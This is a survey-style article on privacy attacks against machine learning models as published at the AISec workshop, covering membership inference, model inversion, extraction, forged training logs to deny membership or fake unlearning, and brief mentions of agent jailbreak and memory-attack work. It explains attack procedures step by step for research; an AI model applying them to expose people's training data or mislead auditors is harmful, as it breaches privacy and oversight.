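# Privacy attacks on machine learning models in the papers of the AISec workshop

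## AISec and the growth of privacy in its programme

A machine learning model is a program that learns its rules from examples, called training data, which often describe people such as patients, account holders and email writers. In a privacy attack, someone tries to recover information that its owner meant to keep private. The attacker may want to know whether one person's record was in the training data (membership inference), what that data looked like (model inversion), or how the model works in order to copy it (model extraction). Researchers publish these attacks, and defences against them, at conferences on computer security and machine learning. One regular venue is the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec), which has met every year since 2008 alongside the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), one of the four leading academic conferences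 in computer security.

The first AISec workshop met in Alexandria, Virginia, according to *Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec)* in the computer science bibliography dblp. The one-day workshop met for the nineteenth time in The Hague on 15 November 2026. AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026) limits papers to ten double-column pages, plus two for references and appendices. Papers are archival, meaning that ACM publishes them in its digital library and authors may not submit work that is already published or under review elsewhere. Many machine learning workshops let authors take the same paper to a larger conference afterwards, but AISec authors have to choose between the two.

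The workshop was small for most of its history. In 2016 it accepted 12 papers out of 38 submissions, then a record, according to the chairs' foreword (ACM, 2016). In 2019 it accepted 10 full papers out of 40, according to the foreword reproduced on Ben-Gurion University's page *Yuval Elovici*. The 2026 programme had 39 papers, all shown as posters, and eight of them also had a ten-minute talk.

### What attackers want and what they can see

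Early work in the field studied filters, which are models that sort spam from ordinary mail or intrusions from normal network traffic. Attackers want a filter to give a wrong answer, and they can do this in two ways. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model misjudges it, as when a spammer pads a message with words common in ordinary mail. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the resulting model gives wrong answers.

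*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) works through two examples of poisoning. In the first, the attacker sends messages containing an entire dictionary to a spam filter called SpamBayes. The filter trains on them as spam, so it treats every word in the dictionary as a stronger sign of spam and starts to block legitimate mail, and the user may eventually switch it off. In the second, the target is a detector of unusual traffic on a backbone network. During the training week, the attacker adds junk traffic along the route of the planned attack so that large surges there look normal. When the junk raised average traffic on the links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of later denial-of-service attacks, up from 3.67%.

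A privacy attack can succeed even if the model classifies every input correctly, because the attacker can learn from those answers who was in the training data.

An attacker's capabilities depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training. With black-box access, the attacker has only the outputs, which for a classifier usually include a confidence score for each class. With label-only access, the attacker gets only the predicted class. Confidence scores change slightly when the input changes slightly. *ZOO*, an evasion paper by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues at AISec 2017, used these changes to estimate the gradient (the direction of change that most affects the output), which a white-box attacker could compute directly. An attacker with only labels must search for the points where the predicted class changes, which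 generally takes more queries. The same three levels apply to privacy attacks, and a defence that works at one level may fail at another.

### The taxonomy of 2011

The paper by Huang and colleagues grew out of a talk that its co-author J. D. Tygar gave at AISec in 2010, and it classifies attacks by three properties. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory ones, which only probe the finished model. The second, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks on a few chosen points to indiscriminate ones. The third is the kind of security violation. An integrity violation lets harmful inputs through, an availability violation causes so many errors that the system becomes useless, and a privacy violation gives the attacker confidential information from the learner. Under this scheme, the spammer's padding is an exploratory integrity attack,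 and the dictionary mail is a causative, indiscriminate availability attack. Membership inference against one named patient would be an exploratory, targeted privacy attack, though the scheme does not use that term.

Privacy was a late entry. The group's earlier version of the taxonomy had only integrity and availability, and Huang and colleagues discuss privacy apart from the other two because they regard it as "qualitatively different". Their formal model shows why it fits badly. They describe security as a game in four steps:

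1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm *H*.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data on which the model will be judged. Either may do nothing.
3. *H* produces a model *f* from the training data, corrupted or not.
4. For each evaluation point (*x*, *y*), the two sides compare the prediction *f*(*x*) with the true label *y*.

The attacker succeeds by making *f*(*x*) differ from *y*. Someone who only reads the predictions to work out what was in the training set changes none of them, so there is no loss in the game. Privacy therefore needs a different measure, and Huang and colleagues take up differential privacy, Cynthia Dwork's guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output only slightly.

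They describe two ways to violate privacy. An attacker with access to a released statistic or model may probe it for information about the training data. An attacker who controls some of the training examples may also try to manipulate the learner into revealing the others, which would make poisoning a tool for privacy attacks.

Huang and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. They advise designers to assume that an attacker knows the learning algorithm, but are readier to assume that the attacker does not know the data, since other parts of a system often protect it. This is sensible for modelling evasion and poisoning. In a privacy attack, however, the attacker is trying to learn the data, so the main question is whether the model undoes that protection.

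Huang and colleagues also discuss model extraction. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek had shown that an attacker could evade a linear filter by first using queries to estimate the parameters of the plane that separates spam from other mail, which amounts to extracting the model. Huang and colleagues treat this as a wasteful step towards evasion, because their own search finds an input that gets past the filter with little change to the attacker's message, without reconstructing the full boundary. It needs only a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem. Model extraction thus entered this literature as a means to evasion, which may help explain why AISec's chairs have sometimes grouped it with evasion and poisoning and sometimes with privacy.

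### Privacy papers by edition

The table below gives the number of full papers from 2014 onwards. A paper counts as a privacy paper if the chairs put it in a session with "privacy" in its title and its subject is the protection or leakage of data or of a model. Papers on unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen records from a trained model, also count. The lists of papers for 2014 and 2023 to 2026 come from AISec's own pages. Those for 2018, 2020 and 2022 come from the proceedings pages of ACM SIGSAC, the ACM group behind CCS, and those for 2015 to 2017, 2019 and 2021 come from dblp.

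| Year | All papers | Privacy papers | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12 | 1 | Two opening sessions, "Privacy, Learning and Security" (5 papers) |
| 2015 | 9 | 3 | Opening session, "Privacy, Learning and Security" |
| 2016 | 12 | 4 | Closing session, "Privacy" |
| 2017 | 11 | 0 | None |
| 2018 | 9 | 0 | None |
| 2019 | 10 | 2 | Opening session, "Privacy-preserving Machine Learning" |
| 2020 | 11 | 1 | None for privacy alone; "Machine Learning for Security and Privacy" (3 papers) |
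| 2021 | 17 | 2 | Closing session, "Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning" |
| 2022 | 14 | 5 | Opening session, same title |
| 2023 | 21 | 6 | First group of posters, same title |
| 2024 | 18 | 4 | Second poster session, same title |
| 2025 | 24 | 7 | "Privacy, Unlearning, and Incident Reporting" (10 papers) |
| 2026 | 39 | no separate figure | "Security and Privacy of AI" (24 papers) |

Privacy's share of the papers fell and then recovered to slightly above its earlier level. It made up 8 of 33 papers from 2014 to 2016 (24%), 5 of 58 from 2017 to 2021 (9%), and 22 of 77 from 2022 to 2025 (29%). In 2017, the only privacy contribution was a one-page abstract on differential privacy, and the programme focused largely on evasion and poisoning. Besides *ZOO*, it included Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's paper on bypassing ten methods for detecting evasion, and a session on defences against poisoning.

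The kind of paper did change. Of the three papers from 2015, one describes a protocol for fitting a linear regression to data held in several places, and the other two describe methods for differential privacy. Two of the four from 2016, both by Kumar Sharad, are about how well the anonymisation of social networks holds and how to undo it. The target of attack in these two is a published dataset rather than a trained model. The other two are on differentially private learning. Both papers from 2019 are on federated learning, in which many data holders train one model together by sending updates instead of their data. From 2014 to 2020, no title in the AISec programme mentions membership inference, model inversion or model extraction.

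The first two papers on extracting information from models appeared in 2021. Shadi Rahimian, Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and Mario Fritz wrote about membership inference and defences against it, and Zhanyuan Zhang, Yizheng Chen and David Wagner wrote about detecting the queries of someone extracting a model. In 2022, three of the five privacy papers were about membership inference. Across the five editions from 2021 to 2025, about a dozen titles concern attacks that exploit what a model or its training process reveals, and one of these papers, on model extraction, won the best paper award in 2024. Any growth in privacy work at AISec was in this area, while the older interest in learning privately continued.

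This evidence is rough. The chairs choose the session titles, and often group papers to fill the timetable. In 2014 four of the five papers under "Privacy, Learning and Security" were about something other than privacy, including the poisoning of malware clustering, and in 2025 the privacy session included a paper on planning responses to security incidents. Chairs also placed privacy papers in other sessions. In 2021 the paper on extraction queries was under adversarial machine learning, and in 2024 *Music to My Ears*, on using the sounds of a graphics processor to steal intellectual property, was under system security. With nine to twelve papers in a programme, a single paper moves the privacy share by 8 to 11 percentage points. The figures also cover only accepted papers, not submissions, so a high share may reflect the reviewers' taste as much as the field's interest. Most of these problems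 are too small to explain the swing from 9% to 29%, but they could explain the difference between 24% and 29%.

### The other places where this work appears

None of the main attacks was first published at AISec. Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues introduced the term "model inversion" at *Usenix Security 2014*, in a study of models that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Florian Tramèr and colleagues published the first well-known extraction attacks at the same conference in 2016. Reza Shokri and colleagues published the first membership inference attack on machine learning models at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. DP-SGD, the standard method for differentially private training, became widely known through a paper in the main track of CCS in 2016. That track also had a session called "Differential Privacy" in the same week as AISec's four privacy papers (ACM SIGSAC,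 2016).

AISec published follow-up work, and its first title on membership inference came four years after Shokri's paper. Its papers tend to apply a known attack to a new kind of model (graph neural networks in 2022, image segmentation in 2023, generators of tabular data in 2025), assume an attacker with less information or access, or test a defence that needs fewer resources. The archival rule is probably part of the reason, because authors who believe they have a new class of attack will not put it in a ten-page workshop paper that they cannot publish again.

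Many of the workshop's contributors and editors had written the original attack papers, so the delay does not mean that they were unaware of the attacks. Eric Lantz and David Page co-wrote the warfarin study, and a year later they and Kendrick Boyd published both of the differential privacy papers at AISec 2015. Tramèr co-edited the AISec proceedings of 2022 and 2023. Carlini, who has published on membership inference at the large conferences, co-edited those of 2019 and 2021. Benjamin Rubinstein, who co-wrote the 2011 taxonomy, was an editor in 2011 and 2014 and had a paper on certified robustness in 2024.

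AISec also competes for privacy papers with other workshops at ACM CCS. *CCS 2017 Program* (2017) lists two privacy workshops on the Monday of the conference week and AISec on the Friday. One was the Workshop on Privacy in the Electronic Society (WPES), which mostly covers concerns older than machine learning. In dblp's *WPES@CCS 2015* (2015), the opening sessions are on the privacy of the web and social networks and on mobile phones and location. The other, Theory and Practice of Differential Privacy (TPDP), was an obvious venue for the kind of paper that AISec had published in 2015 and 2016. In 2020 CCS hosted Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Practice (PPMLP), and AISec had no privacy session. The overlap between rival workshops and AISec's thin years for privacy, 2017 and 2020, proves little, but it is a reason not to attribute the gaps to a lack of interest among researchers.

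The Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS), the main annual conference on privacy technology, is less closely connected to AISec. It is independent of CCS and publishes its papers in its own journal, which has several issues a year and allows authors to revise and resubmit. Attacks on models appear there alongside work on anonymous communication and online tracking, and privacy specialists review them. At AISec, the same attacks appear alongside work on malware detectors and evasion, for an audience used to asking what an adversary can see and what resources each query uses.

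### Agents and the keynotes of 2025 and 2026

AISec's keynotes covered privacy in machine learning well before they covered agents, which are language models that act through tools on a user's behalf. Nicolas Papernot surveyed security and privacy together in 2018. Carmela Troncoso argued in 2023 that decentralised learning fails to protect privacy and creates more opportunities for attack, and in 2024 Giovanni Cherubin urged engineers to name the threats they care about before they tune a private learning method. Two of the three keynotes in 2025 were about agents, and the third, by Katherine Lee of OpenAI, was about unlearning. Both keynotes in 2026 were about language models and agents.

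Two talks about AI agents treated privacy as control over how information flows. In 2025, Eugene Bagdasarian started from contextual integrity, a theory in which privacy means that information flows as the norms of a given setting allow. Booking a trip, for example, calls for different controls from answering an email. In his design, a language model infers the setting and drafts restrictions on tools and data, and a separate engine enforces them. In 2026, Boris Köpf of Microsoft proposed attaching confidentiality labels to data, tracking the labels through every step the agent takes, and blocking any flow that a fixed policy forbids. Both talks addressed the danger that an agent will pass on what it has just read in someone's inbox. Differentially private training would not help, because the agent can reveal information about a person who never appeared in the training data.

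The workshop has not dropped its older concern with privacy. Up to 2025 its call for papers attributed privacy problems to "the abundance and accessibility of data"; the 2026 call mentions "the possibility to extract sensitive data from trained models". But the 2026 programme no longer lists privacy separately. The 24 posters in the session "Security and Privacy of AI" are an upper limit on its privacy papers, because the session also covers other topics. The runner-up for its award, for example, is a benchmark of attacks on the persistent memory of agents. The award went to *PromptLeaks*, by Kobe Sauwens and colleagues at KU Leuven, which is about "data leakage" in guardrails and automated jailbreak tools. In machine learning that phrase also commonly means that test examples appear in the training data, so it may not refer to personal data here.

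## Membership inference: was this record in the training data?

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data, which can itself reveal something private. In an example from *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an insurance company obtains synthetic data that a hospital generated from its cancer patients' records. If the company can tell that an applicant's record was in the original data, it learns that the applicant was diagnosed with cancer. The idea is older than its use on machine learning. In 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues showed that summary statistics about a mixture of many people's DNA could reveal whether one person's DNA was in it.

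### The guessing game and the shadow model

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, define the attack as a game between the model's owner and an attacker:

1. The owner draws a dataset *D* from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The owner flips a coin. On heads, the owner picks a record from *D*. On tails, the owner draws a fresh record from the same population that is not in *D*.
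3. The owner hands the record to the attacker, who has access to the model and may know something about the population.
4. The attacker guesses which way the coin fell.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so an accuracy of 50% means that the attack has failed.

Attackers can do better because many models overfit: they fit their training examples more closely than new data, and give more confident answers on them. But the attacker does not know what this difference looks like in the target model, whose training data is secret. In 2017 Shokri and colleagues got round this with shadow models, which the attacker trains and therefore knows completely. Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *Sampling Attacks*, use a simplified version:

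1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and splits it in two.
2. The attacker trains a shadow model on one half, which makes those records its members.
3. The attacker queries the shadow model with both halves and collects the confidence scores.
4. The attacker trains a second model, the attack classifier, to tell members' scores from non-members' scores.
5. The attacker queries the target model with the disputed record and passes its scores to the attack classifier.

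Shokri and colleagues used several shadow models and several attack classifiers, while this version uses one of each. A still simpler attack uses neither and classifies a record as a member if the model's highest confidence score is above some threshold.

Rahimian and colleagues compared the last two attacks on eight datasets. They measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The simple threshold did about as well as the shadow model. Both attacks failed, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.51, against a handwritten-digit classifier that was right on 98% of new images. They reached 0.76 and 0.75 against a classifier for the 100 image classes of CIFAR-100 that was right on only 35% of new images. Earlier papers had reported successful attacks on digit classifiers, and Rahimian and colleagues attribute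 the difference to better network design and to stopping training before the model overfits.

### When members are rare

In the membership inference game, half of the candidate records are in the training data. In practice, the share may be far lower, which changes how useful an attack is.

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate records, of which 100 were in the training data. The attack has a true positive rate (TPR, the share of members correctly called members) of 60%, and a false positive rate (FPR, the share of non-members wrongly called members) of 40%. In the coin-flip game it would be right 60% of the time. Here it accuses 60 members and 3,960 non-members, so only about 1.5% of the accused are members. Picking candidates at random would give 1%. In general, if a share π of the candidates are members, the share of accusations that are correct is

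π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

When π is small, the share of flagged records that are really members depends mostly on the FPR. An attack with a TPR of 6% and an FPR of 0.1% finds only 6 of the 100 members, but it wrongly flags only about 10 non-members, so 38% of the records it flags are members. In the coin-flip game, its accuracy would be 53%, barely better than guessing.

Researchers increasingly measure how many members an attack finds at a low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues designed the LiRA attack to work well at such rates. It trains some shadow models with the record in question and others without it, then checks which group's errors on that record better match the target model's error. Most AISec papers on membership inference still report accuracy or AUC as their main metric.

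### Attacks that need only the label

The attacks so far use the model's confidence scores. The sampling attack of Rahimian and colleagues (AISec 2021) estimates those scores when the owner publishes only the predicted class. The attacker makes 100 slightly altered copies of the record, by adding noise to an image or flipping a few yes/no fields, and asks the model to label each one. If 90 copies are labelled "cat", the attacker takes 90% as the model's confidence in "cat" and applies the usual threshold. A shadow model helps the attacker decide how much to alter the copies.

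The table gives the AUC of an attack that uses full confidence scores, then of the sampling attack against an undefended model and against two defences. One defence, DP-SGD, clips each record's gradient and adds noise during training. The other, randomised response, returns the model's real label with probability 3/4 and otherwise a random different one.

| Dataset | Full scores | Labels only | Labels only, DP-SGD | Labels only, randomised response |
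|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Purchase100 (shopping) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Texas100 (hospital stays) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Location (places visited) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

Hiding the scores barely helped on the three datasets of yes/no fields. Randomised response helped somewhat, but it makes about a quarter of a model's correct predictions wrong, which would cut the Location model's accuracy from 61% to about 46%.

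DP-SGD looks much better, but its formal guarantee promised almost no privacy here. Rahimian and colleagues added the most noise that kept a model within 80% of its original accuracy. The resulting ε, the main number in the privacy budget, ranged from about 100 for Location to about a billion for CIFAR-10, and a useful guarantee needs a far smaller ε. They suggest the defence worked anyway because these attacks use very little of what the model reveals. The AUCs near 0.5 are therefore evidence only about these attacks, and a stronger attack might still succeed against the same models.

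The AISec version, *Differential Privacy Defenses and Sampling Attacks for Membership Inference* (2021), calls this "the first attack which only relies on the predicted class label". Christopher Choquette-Choo, Tramèr, Carlini and Papernot had published label-only attacks at the machine learning conference ICML four months earlier, and Zheng Li and Yang Zhang published theirs in the main track of CCS the same week as AISec. All three groups had posted preprints in the summer of 2020, so this looks like simultaneous discovery.

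The attacks are based on the intuition that a model's label is harder to change for a record it was trained on. The ICML paper tests whether the label survives ordinary changes, such as shifting or rotating an image, and also searches for the smallest change that alters it. Li and Zhang use a similar search, which usually takes many more than 100 queries. They also describe an attack that needs fewer queries. The attacker has the target model label a shadow dataset, trains a shadow model on those labels, and reads the confidence scores from the shadow model.

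### Graphs, images and tables

Three later AISec papers applied membership inference to models with other kinds of output. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Node-Level Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Conti, Li and colleagues attacked models that classify the nodes of a network, such as people in a social network, partly from the nodes they connect to. The attacker queries the model about a node with and without its neighbours, overwrites part of the node's data with extreme values, removes its links one at a time, and records when the predicted label is still correct. An attack classifier, trained on the same kinds of results from a shadow model, then decides whether the node was in the training data.

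The attack's accuracy ranged from 56% to 61% across four datasets and four kinds of graph model. On PubMed, it scored 59.6%, compared with about 50.5% for four earlier attacks that had access to confidence scores. On Cora_ML, the earlier attacks did better, scoring 63% to 69% against 61.3%. The comparison may favor the new attack, since Conti and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier ones might not reach their published results in this set-up.

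They also report a TPR of between 2.6% and 6.5% at a low FPR. This FPR is 10% in their text but 1% in their results table. The 1% figure is much more plausible, because at an FPR of 10% even random accusations would catch 10% of members. If 1% of candidates were members, about 94% of accusations would be wrong even at a TPR of 6.5%.

The way researchers pick the test data can also inflate such figures. When Conti and colleagues balanced the classes among members but not among non-members, the attack's accuracy on one dataset rose from 59% to 66%. The attack takes the node's true class as an input, so it could exploit differences in class frequency between members and non-members without detecting any memorisation. *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Dai and Lu, 2025) reports up to 82.5% accuracy on a related task, where each record is a whole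 graph.

Image segmentation models seem to leak more. They assign a class to every pixel, for instance to outline a liver in a scan, so each answer contains much more information than one label. *Segmentations-Leak* (2019) was the first work to attack them. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Semantic Segmentation Models* (Chobola, Usynin and Kaissis, 2022, published by AISec in 2023) compared attackers with different knowledge. On liver scans, an attacker who saw only the model's outline reached 62.3% accuracy. One who also had the correct outline reached 85.7%, and 93.3% on images of intestinal polyps. Checking only whether the model's error was below a threshold gave 80.6% on the liver scans but was the best attack at low false positive rates.

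These models were trained on only 300 to 500 images, and the attacker knew their training settings. When Chobola and colleagues raised the number of liver images from 500 to 900, the accuracy of the strongest attack fell from 85.7% to 65.2%. They also tried poisoning the training data by stamping a small mark on some images and erasing the liver from the matching outlines. Huang and colleagues had suggested in 2011 that poisoning might aid privacy attacks, but the best accuracy on a poisoned model was 82.1%, lower than without poisoning.

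Their tests of defences show how much depends on the attack:

| Defence (liver scans) | Accuracy of attack with correct outline | Accuracy of error-threshold attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 80.6% |
| Publish labels without scores | 67.0% | 75.3% |
| Train on random crops | 55.3% | 50.3% |
| Penalise the model when a simulated attack succeeds | 51.7% | 60.6% |
| Knowledge distillation | 52.8% | 50.2% |
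| DP-SGD (ε = 8.5) | 50.2% | 49.9% |

DP-SGD, this time with a much smaller ε, gave the best protection but made the outlines much worse. Knowledge distillation protected nearly as well without this loss of quality. In distillation, the owner trains a teacher model on the private data, uses it to label other data, and trains a student model on those labels. The owner deploys only the student, which was not trained on any private records.

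Federico Mazzone and colleagues had presented an adjustable version of this defence at AISec the year before. Their tool repeats the distillation several times and blurs the teacher's confidence scores each time, so the owner can choose how much accuracy to give up. According to their abstract in ACM's *AISec'22* (2022), it made a black-box attack completely ineffective and a white-box attack much less accurate, while reducing test accuracy by 0.6%. The defence needs a second dataset, and the abstract says it works even when that data differs from the private data.

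Attacks on synthetic data may not require querying the model. Ward and colleagues assume that the attacker has only the published synthetic table and a reference sample from the same population. Some attacks in this setting measure the distance from the disputed record to its nearest synthetic neighbour. Others check whether synthetic records are denser around it than reference records, which would suggest that the generator overfitted its training data.

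Ward and colleagues ran eight such attacks on the output of nine generators trained on 57 datasets. The most successful attack had the highest AUC in 16.2% of runs and the highest TPR at 10% FPR in 19.1%. An attacker who does not know the generator therefore cannot tell which attack to use, and a data owner who tests with only one may miss a leak. Combining several attacks gave a better average rank than any single attack, though no combination was best in every case. Adding a mediocre attack could improve a combination more than adding a good one if the mediocre attack picked up a different signal.

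### Inference about a whole dataset

Dataset inference tests whether a whole set of records, such as all photographs of one person, was in the training data. It can succeed even when the evidence is far too weak to determine whether any single record was included.

Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, used response time as evidence of membership. An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes around each object, then removes the duplicates in a clean-up step. More boxes take longer to clean up, so the response time reveals something about the model's internal state even if the attacker ignores its answers. To enlarge the effect, they tiled each image in a five-by-five grid, and they also subtracted the time that the neural network needs for an image of that size.

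The clean-up took at least 75 seconds for 6.8% of training images and 2.9% of other images. One slow response is weak evidence about a single image, but in a set of 1,000 images the attacker would expect about 68 slow responses if the detector had trained on them and 29 if it had not, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Biton and colleagues calculated that the bound on the false positive rate falls exponentially as the set grows. They did not run the attack many times to measure the rate, and their attacker starts with known members and non-members for comparison. Making every response equally slow would stop the leak, but each response would then take as long as the worst-case clean-up, which can be minutes or even hours.

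### Denying membership with a forged log

Kong and colleagues raised a different objection at AISec 2022 and developed it in their longer paper of 2023. Even if the attacker is right, they argue, the owner can plausibly deny it:

1. A model learns through many small updates, each computed from a small batch of records. The owner can log every batch and every intermediate version of the model, so that an outsider can recompute the updates.
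2. Hardware differences cause small rounding errors, so the outsider has to accept updates that match only approximately.
3. For most records, the owner can find a batch without the disputed record that gives nearly the same update. Kong and colleagues try 200 random batches and keep the closest.
4. The owner replaces every batch that contained the record. The forged log then shows that the model could have come from data without it.

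A forgery counts as valid if standard membership attacks give the same answers on the forged model as on the original. By this test, a model owner could deny membership for at least 98.8% of the records in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. Forgery does not work for unusual records, because no other batch has a similar effect, or against an attacker who knows the exact size of the dataset. The log would also expose everyone else's data, so the owner and the accuser would have to rely on a trusted third party or a cryptographic proof.

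The weak point is the second step. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the size of the rounding errors by recomputing honest logs on two kinds of graphics processor. When a forger had to replace every record in a batch, the error in the forged updates was at least 10,000 times the largest rounding error at standard precision. Replacing a single record, the case Kong and colleagues care about, is easier, but the error was still between about ten and nearly 100,000 times the rounding error. A record comes up once in every pass through the data, so one bad match can expose the forgery.

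Teodora Baluta and colleagues would accept no error at all, since the same software on the same hardware can reproduce training exactly. Suliman and colleagues confirmed this, but found that an honest log fails the test on a different processor. They consider zero tolerance unrealistic when the original machine is unavailable. Setting a fair threshold is also hard. In one of their examples, the verifier's own machine gives errors of about 10⁻⁸, while an honest log from another machine is off by 10⁻⁶.

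The argument also has a gap. The forger chooses each replacement batch because it imitates one that contained the disputed record, so the record still influences the result. An honest run without that record would have had no such batch to imitate. Showing that the model could have come from other data creates doubt only if the accuser has to exclude every alternative. In a civil case, the accuser often has to show only that a claim is more likely than not.

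Forgery matters more for unlearning, where an owner has to show that a model no longer depends on a deleted record. Exact unlearning means retraining without the record. An owner could leave the model unchanged and use a convincing forged log to claim it had been retrained. Anvith Thudi and colleagues, who introduced forging, concluded that nobody can prove unlearning from the model's parameters alone, and that someone has to audit the process. Suliman and colleagues' results suggest that a careful auditor would catch the existing forgeries.

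Running a membership attack on the deleted records is a weaker check than inspecting a retraining log. If an attack finds only 6% of members at a low false positive rate, failing to find a deleted record is poor evidence that it has gone. This affects work such as the three unlearning papers in AISec's 2025 programme. One, by Christian Troiani and colleagues, uses sharding, which generally means splitting the training data so that a deletion requires retraining only the part of the model that used the record. An auditor could check that retraining from a log. Another, by Changsheng Wang and colleagues, is about large language models, which are usually too expensive to retrain in full, so there is often no such log.

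### How serious the threat is

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) disputes that releasing a trained model is about as risky as releasing its data, an assumption he sees behind new regulation. He reviews the main families of attack, including membership inference, and concludes that most seem less effective in the real world than a first look at the literature suggests.

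The AISec results give him considerable support. The attackers usually have data from the same population as the target model's training data, and often know how the owner trained the model. Usually half the records in the test set are members of the training data. The attacks are most accurate against models trained on a few hundred images, and their accuracy falls quickly as the training set grows.

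Membership inference can be more reliable against fine-tuned language models. A company that fine-tunes a general model for its own work often uses a small, sensitive dataset, and an attacker may have good reason to think that many of the candidate records are in it. If half of them are, an attack with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% is correct for 60% of the records it flags as members, compared with 1.5% when only 1% of the candidates are in the dataset.

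A text may get a high score because it is easy to predict, whether or not the model trained on it. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much better the model could still get at predicting the text, since there is little left to gain on a text from the training data. To do this without any training, the attack puts related public text, or an altered copy of the text itself, into the prompt as context. In tests on three tasks and several models, it clearly beat earlier black-box attacks, particularly at low FPRs, where improvement matters most.

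## Model inversion and model extraction: recovering the data or the model

In membership inference, the attacker already has the record. In model inversion, the attacker lacks some or all of it and uses the model to fill in the rest. The standard example comes from a paper by Matthew Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart at CCS 2015. Their target was a face recognition model that could tell 40 people apart, and the attacker knew only a person's name:

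1. The attacker starts with a blank image and asks how confident the model is that it shows that person.
2. The attacker works out which small changes to the pixels would raise the confidence, and makes them.
3. The attacker repeats this until the confidence stops rising.

The result is a blurry face. Skilled crowd workers who saw it could pick the right person out of a line-up 95% of the time.

Researchers use "inversion" for several different results:

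| What the attacker recovers | Example |
|---|---|
| A training record | A passage that a language model repeats word for word from its training data |
| A typical member of a class | An image that a classifier is very sure shows a cat |
| One attribute of a known person (attribute inference) | A patient's gene variant, worked out from their age and drug dose |
| A property of the whole dataset (property inference) | The share of women among a hospital's patients |

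In face recognition, it is easy to confuse recovering a typical member of a class with recovering a training record, because each class is one person and a typical member looks like that person. Model inversion on the class "cat" gives a generic cat that may match no training photo. A convincing picture of a face is therefore weak evidence that a training record has leaked. To show a leak, the picture would have to resemble the training photos more than it resembles other photos of the same person.

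Papers still use the terms "inversion" and "extraction" differently. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, counts attribute inference as "partial inversion" because the attacker recovers one hidden field. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), on brain-computer interfaces, uses "extraction" to cover inversion, membership inference and the copying of models.

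### When the person was not in the data

Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 patients on a low dose in a hospital's data carry a certain gene variant, and that the hospital's model reflects this. An attacker who knows that Ann takes a low dose can guess with 80% confidence that she carries the variant, even if she has never been to that hospital. If she was one of the 800, removing her record would leave 799 of 999, or 79.98%, a change of only 0.02 percentage points.

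Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, made this objection to the 2014 warfarin study, which inferred patients' genes from their doses. He considered the attack mostly ordinary statistical inference. In 2018 Samuel Yeom and colleagues, including Fredrikson and Jha, proposed a measure that accounts for this. It is how much more often an attack guesses the attribute correctly for people in the training data than for people outside it. By that measure, the model has leaked almost nothing about Ann.

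She may still be harmed, for instance if an insurer acts on the guess. But her complaint would be about what the insurer infers and does, and deleting her record would not help. The distinction gets weaker as the group gets smaller. If the data covers ten employees of one firm and all ten have the trait, the group statistic reveals that each of them has it.

An attribute inference attack's accuracy on training records alone therefore does not show how much those records leaked. One way to separate leakage from general patterns in the population is to compare versions of a model, as Tian Hui, Farhad Farokhi and Olga Ohrimenko did at AISec 2023. They considered an owner who changes a field, such as marital status, in one or more records and retrains the model. The attacker queries the model from before and after the change and compares their confidence. General patterns affect both versions,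 so they largely cancel out, and much of the remaining difference comes from the changed records.

The abstract of a paper in the *Proceedings of the 16th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2023) reports tests on two public datasets, with logistic regression and small neural networks. Snapshots of a model from before and after an update could leak more than the updated model alone. Records with rare values were more exposed. The attacker also guessed better when several records changed from the same old value to the same new one, because repeated changes affect the model more. This matters for any service that updates its model regularly, since users can save the old model's answers.

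AISec appears to have published no new model inversion attack in the strict sense of reconstructing training records from a finished model. No title from 2014 to 2025 mentions model inversion. The closest attacks recover a single field of a record or exploit the messages that participants exchange during training.

### Labels in federated updates

Federated learning keeps each participant's data away from the server, but the updates the server receives still depend on that data. At AISec in 2024, Nadav Gat and Mahmood Sharif presented *Harmful Bias*, an attack that recovers the labels of the training data from one part of the update.

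The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class and adds a constant, the bias *b*. It then converts the scores into confidences *p* that sum to 1. The usual training loss is −ln *p* for the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the bias of class *k* is

*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ,

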